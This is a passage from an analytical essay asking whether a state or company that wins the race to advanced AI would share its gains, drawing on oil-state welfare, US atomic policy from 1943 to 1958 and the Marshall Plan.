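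Drago and Laine doubt that politics would correct this. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large fall in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or plague. Britain partly fits this pattern, because much of the long rise in its taxes came with the First World War, but its pensions and health insurance came before the war.

Foreigners would have even less hope of support. They don't pay tax to the winner's government or serve in its army, so it never had much reason of this kind to look after them. Drago and Laine think states would find it difficult to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and they expect something like a "global caste system" based on country of birth. Emigrating would help less, because rich countries admit foreigners largely for their work.

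### What oil did to other countries

The main evidence for the intelligence curse is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments must tax AI tokens before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for free schools and hospitals.

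The statistical evidence is mixed. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, review the cross-country studies and report that most find that resource income does harm. Countries with more of it tend to spend less on health and education, have higher death rates among children under five, and send fewer teenagers to secondary school.

But most of these studies compare countries with similar income per person, which can make oil look worse than it is. Suppose oil raises a country's income from $5,000 to $20,000 a person, and child deaths fall from 100 to 60 per 1,000 births. A country that reached $20,000 through manufacturing might have only 20. The comparison makes it look as if oil caused 40 extra child deaths per 1,000 births, though the oil country is much better off than it was. A few studies have instead adjusted only for conditions from before the oil, and they find that resources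 improved people's lives.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Some find that it does, but only since about 1980, after governments in developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies used to collect. If they are right, the effect depends largely on who receives the money, so a government that collected little tax from an AI company would be less like an oil state.

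### Why some oil states paid their people

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person a year, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109, because the president's small circle kept most of the money.

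Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers fought a left-wing rebellion that started in the southern region of Dhofar. Sultan Qaboos, who took power from his father in 1970, fought the rebels while building schools, clinics and roads. Eibl and Hertog also compared oil states that faced organised movements trying to take over the central government with oil states that faced none. In the 15 years after such a threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states, and access to health care and education was more equal. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. They found no similar benefit in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to spend on both soldiers and schools.

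Fear also seems to explain some sudden payments. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for more than a year. Officially, this was to mark national anniversaries. Over the next two months, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and salaries.

Fear doesn't explain why Norway shares its oil wealth. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government may spend about 3% of the fund each year, roughly $9,000 a person, through the ordinary budget. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that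 were already fairly democratic did not.

Drago and Laine compare Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has huge mineral wealth and severe poverty. A reader commenting on the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, and a study that follows the same countries before and after they find oil is better evidence than either pair.

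Alaska comes closest to being an uncommitted winner that chose to share. Its largest oil field was discovered in 1968, nine years after it became a state. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights for $900 million, and it spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties in a permanent fund. The legislature later decided to pay residents a yearly dividend, which began in 1982 at $1,000 each.

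Alaska also shows how such an arrangement can weaken. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor halved the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could decide the amount annually. In 2025 they paid $1,000, less than a third of what the formula in state law would have produced. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and legislators have not spent the capital.

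| Place | What citizens received | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $9,000 a person each year in public spending | A strong democracy before the oil |
| Alaska | $1,000 each in 1982 and $1,000 in 2025 | Elected government and a popular dividend |
| Kuwait | About $3,600 each in 2011, plus free food | Fear of unrest, and an elected parliament |
| Oman | Free schools and clinics, and far fewer child deaths | A rebellion that threatened the ruler |
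| Equatorial Guinea | Very little | No strong institutions and no serious threat |

Governments with oil money therefore shared it when voters could remove them or when they feared a revolution. The United States resembles Norway and Alaska, because its elections and courts are much older than AI. China's rulers have more in common with the Gulf monarchies. But a government that got all its income from AI would depend on its people less than any of these do. Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so it still needs its people to work. Saudi Arabia gets about 75%, but even it needs soldiers and police.

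Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large portion of oil wealth can prevent conflict, whereas sharing a small portion can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevented conflict better than transfers to local governments. Small payments may trigger conflict because they help people organise without giving them much to lose. A winner that offered outsiders only a small share could therefore end up less safe than if it had offered nothing.

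### Would any of it reach foreigners?

Nearly all the people who shared in this oil wealth were citizens. About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents were foreigners in 2011, and they didn't get the 1,000 dinars. Alaska planned to give long-standing residents more than recent arrivals, but the United States Supreme Court ruled against the plan in 1982.

Eibl and Hertog's results suggest why people who threaten a winner from abroad may gain less by it. Separatist movements in oil states didn't lead to better welfare the way movements that wanted to run the state did. Separatists want to govern themselves, so schools and clinics are unlikely to satisfy them, and governments usually respond by sending soldiers or withdrawing services. A foreign country that feared an AI winner would also want independence more than clinics.

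After oil prices rose in the 1970s, producers could not use all their new income at home, and several developing countries received large transfers, according to Ahmed, Schwab and Werker. Over the following decades, the Arab donors gave an average of about 1.5% of their national income in aid, several times the rate of most rich countries. This supports the argument that a winner with more than it needs will give some away, but much of the money went to political allies, and Arab governments cut off aid to Egypt after it made peace with Israel in 1979. The transfers also shrank when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s.

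An AI winner might not have a surplus like Saudi Arabia's in 1974, when the country had too few ports, roads and workers to spend its income quickly. A winner with AI workers could design and build its own projects and could always buy more chips, so it would be more like the founder whose project can absorb any amount of money.

### Sharing that keeps outsiders dependent

Even if a winner did share abroad, outsiders might gain little independence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing led by the United States or China will most likely reinforce their dominance. They see it as a rivalry for influence, like foreign aid, in which poorer countries have to choose a side and a supplier. Governments will limit what they share because AI has military uses, and private companies see little profit in poorer markets.

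One precedent for gains not being shared comes from medical research. Poorer countries provide genetic material, such as samples used to develop pandemic products, but usually don't receive the benefits that international agreements promise in return. Another comes from space exploration, which the United Nations has said should benefit all humankind. Most poorer countries have been unable to use space technology to develop their economies.

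Suppose a winner gives a country free AI systems for its hospitals and tax offices, which would otherwise cost $1 billion a year. Ten years later, few people there know how to do the work without them, and replacing them would cost $20 billion. The winner can now threaten to switch the systems off unless the country meets its demands, and the country should agree to almost any demand that costs it less than $20 billion.

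A winner that wanted influence over another country would have a selfish reason to give it AI services, contrary to what a strict reading of the intelligence curse would predict. That makes some sharing more likely, though the country would receive the services only if it obeyed. The winner would be less willing to hand over money or train local engineers, since neither would give it as much control over the country.

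Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with some bargaining power should press for better terms on behalf of others. Their example is India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market. India could ask for access to the best systems and the means to develop its own, but it would have to ask while the AI companies were still competing for its customers. Its interests may also differ from those of smaller countries, so it might accept a good deal for itself and leave them out.

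### Why a winner might share anyway

A winning state or company is made up of people who disagree. A minister in a winning government doesn't know whether her party will lose the next election, and an executive may fear that his rivals will push him out. Both still have a reason to insure themselves against losing their positions, so they may support courts, dividends and limits on power. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument applies fully only when one person, or a group that never splits, controls the winner.

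This helps citizens more than foreigners, who would benefit mainly when one faction wanted allies abroad. It also depends on who commands the AI systems. If the systems all obey one person, the other ministers have little to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. Developers would have to do this training before the win, because a ruler who already controlled the systems would have no reason to allow it.

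The winner may also still need people for years. Drago and Laine expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, and the shortage of robots to slow economic growth. Until enough robots exist, even a clear winner would need electricians, miners and soldiers, and it might need foreign chip factories. Drago and Laine also expect AI to improve gradually enough that several strong powers survive.

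The value of this sharing depends on how quickly the gains grow. Suppose a winner earns $1 trillion in its first year and twice as much each year after that. It needs foreign suppliers for the first three years and shares 10% of its gains during that time. It then gives away $700 billion of the $31 trillion it earns in five years, or about 2%. The suppliers would do much better to use those three years to get something that lasts, such as shares in the company. Citizens may keep their benefits for longer. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to survive the threat that produced them, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around.

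Incentives also don't determine everything people do. Rich countries spend about 2% of their national output on sickness and disability benefits, and many recipients will never pay much tax or threaten a government. Drago and Laine agree that the pull of incentives is "not absolute", and that cultures and institutions can resist it for a long time. But they think incentives win in the long run, and that abundance won't change this because human greed has no natural stopping point. The same rich countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, so this sort of goodwill is much weaker towards foreigners.

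### What remains after a decisive advantage

Many of these replies would fail if the winner had a decisive strategic advantage. It might still need workers or foreign minerals for a while, but it could take what it needed by force. Foreign customers could no longer bargain by threatening to buy from a rival. The winner would also have less reason to make other countries depend on its AI, because it could already make them obey.

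Disagreement within the winning group could still lead to sharing if several people or institutions had to agree before anyone could use the AI systems against opponents. In that case, American voters might keep their dividend. If one person had sole command of the systems, elections would matter only as long as that person chose to respect them.

A decisive advantage weakens every motive for sharing except the winner's values, which would probably be the only reason left to share with outsiders. Drago and Laine consider it extremely dangerous to rely on those values, because nobody could correct or replace a ruler who turned out to be corrupt. They point to the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party took power on the theory that the state would eventually wither away, but Stalin used that power to build a far stronger state.

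MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely, even against people who later regretted them. A generous ruler could have loyal AI systems pay every country a fixed share long after his death, but a selfish ruler could use the same systems to prevent such payments forever.

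## Does a monopolist share? The United States and atomic energy, 1943 to 1958

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It was an uncommitted leader towards the Soviet Union, because it had promised its rivals nothing. In June 1946 it still offered to put its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, under international control. But within a year of the war's end it stopped keeping the secret promises it had made to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

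### How strong the lead was

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these years for lessons about AI and other new technologies. They report that in January 1946 American planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 bombs. At the end of that year they had about seven. The number was so secret that Truman was shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. The American lead was dominant but not decisive, because the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Europe and made a war very costly.

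American officials disagreed about how long the country's atomic monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the government's wartime science, wrote in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, usually said 20 years. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he believed had secured 97% of output by December 1945. Few people knew enough to challenge him, and Truman accepted that the monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves began giving his estimate.

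If Ikenberry is right that winners bargain because they expect their advantage to fade, Groves's estimate gave American officials less reason to bargain.

### What the Acheson-Lilienthal report offered

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who had run a government power company in the Tennessee Valley, led the committee's advisers, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of their proposal. The State Department published it in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

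The advisers thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries owned plants for enriching uranium, inspectors would have to find out what each plant was really for. So the report proposed that only a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, could own such plants. Any enrichment plant in national hands would then be a clear violation, whatever its owner said about it (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch later claimed the same advantage for his own version of the plan.

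The Authority would also own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run its own laboratories, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Countries could operate power reactors under licence. The Authority would supply the fuel, which would be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope (a different form of the same element) to make it useless for bombs.

This would have given outsiders fuel, knowledge and some control over the technology, which is more than the Windfall Clause would give them. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold all of them if the scheme collapsed. Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American AI chips abroad relies on the same principle, since the leader puts part of its advantage where others could seize it.

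The report had two serious weaknesses. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, with no date for the last stage or even for ending bomb production. Denaturing also didn't work well enough, as Groves and several scientists pointed out soon after publication. According to the report, a country with enough skill could reverse the process.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote parts of it. He told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could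 veto that punishment. The plan also called for a survey of raw materials at the start and left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with a larger role for private firms | Each country |
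| First step | Sharing of basic information | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage, with no date | Kept until the controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | No automatic penalties | Swift penalties that nobody can veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

American newspapers mostly liked Baruch's speech. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, even the isolationist New York Daily News called his plan the best one if there had to be a plan, but delegates privately criticised the veto clause as unrealistic. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the clause was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had stressed the clause so much in public that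 he had little room to drop it.

### Who had to go first

The order of the steps was a harder problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrets about its atomic research and about its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue.

An invented example shows how much trust this needed. Suppose the Soviet government values a completed agreement at 10 and no agreement at 4, because it expects to have its own bomb within a few years. If the agreement collapses just after the survey, it loses 20, because American bombers now know where to strike. If q is the chance that the United States will see the agreement through, the Soviet government should accept only when:

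10q − 20(1 − q) > 4

So q must be above 80%. Under Gromyko's plan the United States would take the risk instead. If it also values a completed agreement at 10 and a collapse at −20, but values keeping its monopoly at 6, it needs to be about 87% sure that the Soviet Union will keep its word. Neither government trusted the other that much in 1946. If American officials had believed Bush and Conant, they might have valued the monopoly at only 1, and being 70% sure would have been enough.

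### Why the talks failed

The Commission voted on the American plan in December 1946. Ten countries voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which worked as a veto. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet test. Wu criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

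Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. After Hiroshima, Stalin committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have helped them plan an attack. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so Soviet officials expected any international authority to be American in practice. Disputes over Poland and Iran and the discovery of Soviet spies in early 1946 made this worse.

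Soviet evidence supports this view. Gromyko said some 40 years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Historians think Gromyko's plan was mainly propaganda too.

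The Soviet Union refused, so nobody can know whether the United States would have carried out the last stage. The better evidence is what the Americans involved said and did at the time.

### Sincere and cynical support

Some supporters of international control were clearly sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed its plan could work and was the most realistic answer to the danger. Atomic scientists raised money and lobbied for international control. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped this condition and proposed a simple agreement. The Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and not use its own bombs. He was about to retire, so he had little to lose by proposing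 it and might be remembered for it.

Others changed their minds for practical reasons. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with, and he turned to cooperation late in 1945 after finding that it didn't. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that he set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy.

Public opinion pushed in both directions. Pressure at home made Truman commit to international control before Byrnes could get concessions for it from Moscow. But in September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought it would soon get out. After the spy scandal of February 1946, Americans increasingly wanted the military to control atomic energy. Voters therefore wanted protection from atomic war more than they wanted to share the technology.

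The cynical supporters calculated that negotiating would make them popular and that the Soviet Union would get the blame if the talks failed. Historians largely agree that Baruch and his advisers thought their plan offered as much as the United States safely could. Baruch and his advisers did not try harder to reach a deal because they expected the country to stay far ahead for decades if the talks failed. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, suggesting that Baruch may have designed the plan as propaganda. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

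The plan could attract both groups because the United States would make its real sacrifices last. Someone who never intended to give up any bombs could vote for the early stages, learn about Soviet uranium and then find a reason to stop. An AI leader could similarly promise to share everything once its rivals accepted inspections, while expecting them to refuse. What the leader would hand over in the first year is a better guide to its intentions than such a promise.

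The United States gave its rival some information in the first year, though not out of generosity. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost to the public and define what scientists could discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

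### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

Britain had begun serious work on a bomb before the United States, but it was short of money and materials during the war and moved its scientists into the American project. In January 1943 American officials cut back what they told the British because they thought they could finish alone. Churchill complained repeatedly to Roosevelt, who needed Britain for the war in Europe. On 19 August 1943, at Quebec, the two leaders agreed to resume sharing information.

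Arneson quotes the terms of the Quebec Agreement in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but exchanges about the design and running of large plants would need separate approval. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered "fair and just". The agreement therefore contained something like a sharing pledge that let the winner decide afterwards how much to share.

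Roosevelt went further in September 1944, when Churchill visited him at Hyde Park, his home in New York. They recorded in an aide-mémoire, a note of their conversation, that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt told almost nobody, and the American copy ended up among his naval aide's papers. When he died the following April, Truman took office knowing nothing about the promise.

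On 16 November 1945 Truman signed a new agreement with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. They wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" and asked the Combined Policy Committee, a body of officials from the three countries, to work out the details.

### How Truman read the promise

The trouble began when Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, which is useful for both research and bombs. American officials doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement with the UN, and that publishing it could harm the talks on international control, in which the United States was offering to share atomic energy with everyone.

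Truman wrote in his memoirs that the committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946 (*Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract on Papers Past). Attlee cabled the next day that the November memorandum could not mean less than a full exchange of information and a fair division of uranium. In Arneson's summary of the argument that followed, Attlee said that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help. He added that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on information, which benefited Britain. Truman replied that the words "full and effective" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him he was promising to help build a plutonium plant.

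Truman's reading had some basis in the Quebec Agreement, which treated large plants separately from research even during the war. It is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park note, which covered military and commercial uses. Attlee had asked King to support his interpretation, but a letter in the records of the U.S. State Department (1946) shows that Canada, the third signatory, avoided giving one.

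Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, in August 1946. According to U.S. State Department minutes, Acheson told the Combined Policy Committee that the Act barred any exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain's access to American know-how now depended on an agreement with the Soviet Union, which was already unlikely.

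Truman's administration had not told Congress about the wartime promises. In an interview published as WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, Roger Makins, who negotiated for Britain, says some senators were very upset when they found out. But he doubts that knowing earlier would have changed the law, because many members of Congress believed atomic energy was an American secret they could keep.

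Britain therefore had three promises from two presidents, but none of them helped, because the wording was vague, two were kept secret from most of the officials who would have to carry them out, and neither president could bind Congress. In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told an American diplomat that Washington had not honoured the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements, according to a telegram to the U.S. State Department. The diplomat answered that American law did not allow a full exchange.

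### Uranium reopens the talks

Cooperation had continued where the United States benefited from it. Makins mentions intelligence and the control of raw materials, and Britain had uranium ore that the Americans badly wanted. Under a temporary deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain's programme had barely started, so the country stockpiled ore it could not yet use while American plants ran short.

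In November 1947 the administration consulted Congress's atomic energy committee and decided to reopen talks. Arneson lists five American aims. One was to tidy up the wartime agreements. The other four were all about uranium:

- to get hold of the ore stockpiled in Britain
- to secure a satisfactory share of the Congo's production
- to limit what Britain stored to the needs of its current projects
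- to win British help in negotiating for South African uranium

The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), from a planning meeting on 24 November, describes the talks as being about removing misunderstandings and getting more ore for the United States.

Britain wanted technical answers. According to U.S. State Department notes, its representatives had said earlier in 1947 that their engineers faced specific obstacles that could delay some work by six months or more. They also admitted that most of their questions concerned practical know-how rather than basic science, so the new law stood in the way of answering them. Britain was short of dollars and hoping for Marshall Plan aid, which made American terms harder to refuse.

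On 7 January 1948, the three governments agreed to a modus vivendi, or temporary working arrangement. They recorded it in the minutes of a committee meeting, which avoided a vote in the Senate. A U.S. State Department official remarked that this method seemed to suit American purposes. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, so Britain lost its wartime right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, but it was also released from Churchill's promise about commercial benefits. The governments agreed to exchange information in nine areas, including the design of reactors that produced useful power.

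In Arneson's account, the results were lopsided. The United States "consistently obtains most of the uranium ore", and British stocks fell to what current work required. In practice the Americans shared less information than Britain wanted. In October 1949 a British minister could tell Parliament only that cooperation rested on arrangements made from time to time, not on formal agreements (Hansard 1949).

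This is roughly how the self-interest argument predicts a winner will behave. The United States resumed negotiations when Britain had something it needed, then gave as little as it could in return. But it also had real reasons to be cautious about security. Donald Maclean, listed as a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee in minutes held by the U.S. State Department, was a Soviet spy. In early 1950, the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked for Britain on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to Moscow, ended another attempt at closer cooperation.

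### Sharing after the monopoly ended

By the end of 1952 Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested bombs. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations what became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries would get help with research, medicine and electricity if they promised not to use that help to build weapons. An international agency would hold nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful use.

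Congress made this possible with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed American companies to own reactors and let the government sign cooperation agreements with other countries. In 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors for friendly nations, which counts as sharing under the definition used here. That June, Britain, Canada and Belgium became the first countries to get American agreements that covered power reactors. Britain and Canada had been wartime partners, and Belgium's colony had supplied the uranium ore.

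By then the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Soviet engineers had connected a small reactor to the electricity grid in June 1954, and in January 1955 the Soviet Union promised nuclear help to China and several countries in Eastern Europe. It dismissed Atoms for Peace as propaganda for American dominance. Both countries were probably trying to win friends, and poorer countries got reactors as a result.

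The new international agency, which opened in 1957, was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer had imagined. Summerscales explains that geologists had by then found uranium in many more places, so nobody could hope to own all the mines. The agency mainly checked what countries did with their material.

Summerscales also counts France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful help and later built weapons. France is a doubtful example, because it had its own experts and had begun its research before 1953. India is a clearer one, because it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. The promises recipients made in return for help were therefore no more reliable than Roosevelt's promise to Churchill.

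Britain had to wait until 1958 for help with weapons. That July, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed an agreement the day after the change became law. By then Britain had exploded its own hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had frightened the Americans into wanting stronger allies.

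Makins describes the 1958 agreement as an exchange. When the scientists compared their work, the British turned out to have kept up in basic science and were ahead in places, but they were "miles behind" in engineering. Britain received American engineering and the design of a submarine reactor. Between 1960 and 1979 it sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for 7.5 tonnes of enriched uranium and some tritium, a gas that increases a bomb's yield. Makins thinks the British bomb had made it pointless for the Americans to keep withholding information.

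### Did sharing follow need?

| Period | What the United States wanted | What it shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 to 1945 | Britain's support in the war, and its scientists | Most research, and some plant design |
| 1946 to 1947 | To keep its lead | Little beyond cooperation on ore and intelligence |
| 1948 | Ore that Britain held or had a claim to | Information in nine areas |
| 1953 to 1957 | Influence in competition with the Soviet Union | Reactors, fuel and civil know-how |
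| 1958 onwards | Stronger allies and access to British work | Weapon designs and a submarine reactor |

The dates fit the idea that the United States shared when it needed something. Its promises to Britain explain much less. They were the same in 1947 as in 1946, but the talks reopened only once American plants were short of ore. In 1958, ten years after the Quebec Agreement lapsed, Britain got more than ever.

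Promises may still have mattered a little. Britain negotiated almost continuously for more than ten years to get what it thought it was owed, and its long partnership with the Americans made it the obvious country to share with once the law changed. The United States shared with countries that it both needed and trusted. In the late 1940s, American officials strongly opposed giving information to France because the head of its atomic programme was a Communist.

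The idea that winners share when they have plenty has more support than the table suggests. In 1946 the United States had a handful of bombs and too little uranium, so it had no surplus to share. By the mid-1950s uranium was plentiful and much of the information was no longer secret, so the United States gave up little by sharing. Its rivalry with the Soviet Union also gave it a reason to share. We can't tell from the evidence whether abundance or rivalry explains the sharing, because both changed at about the same time.

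The 1946 offer to the Soviet Union is the main exception, since the United States didn't need Soviet help. It feared an arms race, and some of its officials were sincere about the offer. But it never had to give anything up as a result.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

This is one case, and a single event could have changed its outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian who suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They also warn that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

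Atomic energy differs from AI in several ways, and some of these should make sharing harder for an AI leader. A dangerous AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test or a missile, so an agreement like the one Baruch proposed would be harder to check. More nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, so the United States could help Britain build better bombs in 1958 without making itself less secure. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, so a leader might go on withholding its best systems even from an ally that had nearly caught up.

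Other differences point towards more sharing. Private companies are developing AI and already sell it around the world, whereas governments controlled atomic energy in its first decades. A company doesn't need a treaty to give foreigners access. But its government could still forbid this by law, as Congress stopped Truman's officials from sharing in 1946.

The largest difference is that there was almost no money to be made from atomic energy in 1946. Britain opened the first industrial-scale nuclear power station ten years later, without the American help it had asked for. The Americans were deciding whether to share a weapon and the knowledge of how to make it, which even a generous government might refuse to do. The same government that refused to show Britain how to build a plutonium plant began sending it Marshall Plan money in 1948. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether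 an AI winner would share its profits.

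## Does a winner pay for allies? The Marshall Plan and its contrasts

The Marshall Plan is the best-known case of a winner sharing money. After the Second World War the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and it had promised Europe no share of the proceeds. Between 1948 and 1951 it still gave 16 European countries about $12 billion and lent them more than $1 billion. The United States was far ahead, but the Soviet Union was competing with it for influence in those countries, so the case shows what a winner may pay to keep its allies.

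### What the United States gave

Marshall Plan aid totaled $13.3 billion by June 1952, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). The American Interest (2018) divides this into $11.8 billion in grants and $1.5 billion in loans. Other counts differ slightly, but about nine-tenths of the aid was a gift.

Marshall Plan aid was about 1.1% of American output over the four years and about 3% of the recipients' income. The first year's $4 billion was 13% of the federal budget. American aid to all regions averaged 1.5% of output and peaked at just over 3% in 1948, according to Swaminomics' *Marshall Plan*, a newspaper columnist's essay.

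Today 1.1% of American output is roughly $340 billion a year. That is almost twice what the Windfall Clause would collect from a $2 trillion profit, though the Marshall Plan lasted only four years.

| Country | Aid received | Aid per person (population around 1950) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $1,084 million | $107 |
| Austria | $678 million | $98 |
| Greece | $707 million | $93 |
| France | $2,714 million | $65 |
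| United Kingdom | $3,190 million | $64 |
| Italy | $1,509 million | $32 |
| West Germany | $1,391 million | $28 |
| Turkey | $225 million | $11 |
| Portugal | $51 million | $6 |

The governments divided Marshall Plan money largely according to how many dollars each country lacked to pay for its imports. A poor country that imported little had a small shortage, and Portugal and Turkey, among the poorest countries in the plan, got the least. Italy had one of the strongest Communist parties in Western Europe but got half as much per person as France. So neither poverty nor the Communist threat explains the division well, though either might explain why the United States gave aid at all.

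### What American officials wanted from it

In *Marshall Plan*, the British economist Alec Cairncross found both political and economic reasons behind the American offer of aid. Officials' private papers help separate the two.

American officials feared that Western Europe would go Communist even without a war. The French Communist party had won about 28% of the vote in November 1946. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff, set out early ideas for the aid in his *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* of May 1947, including guarantees against Communist misuse and the power to stop the aid at once. His staff agreed that month that the problem was "both political and economic, and not military". Later that year, their *Résumé of World Situation* called the danger of war "vastly exaggerated" and listed the prospect of American aid among the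 reasons the Communist advance had halted.

The United States was therefore paying to avoid losing friends, which is a different motive from paying a rival not to attack. Suppose, to take an invented example, that Communist governments in Western Europe would have forced the United States to spend an extra 5% of its output on defence each year for ten years. The plan cost about 4.5% of one year's output, so it would have paid for itself if it cut the chance of that outcome by at least nine percentage points. Supporters did tell Congress that the plan would reduce the need for military spending, but the saving never came because the Korean War began in June 1950 and the defence budget more than doubled.

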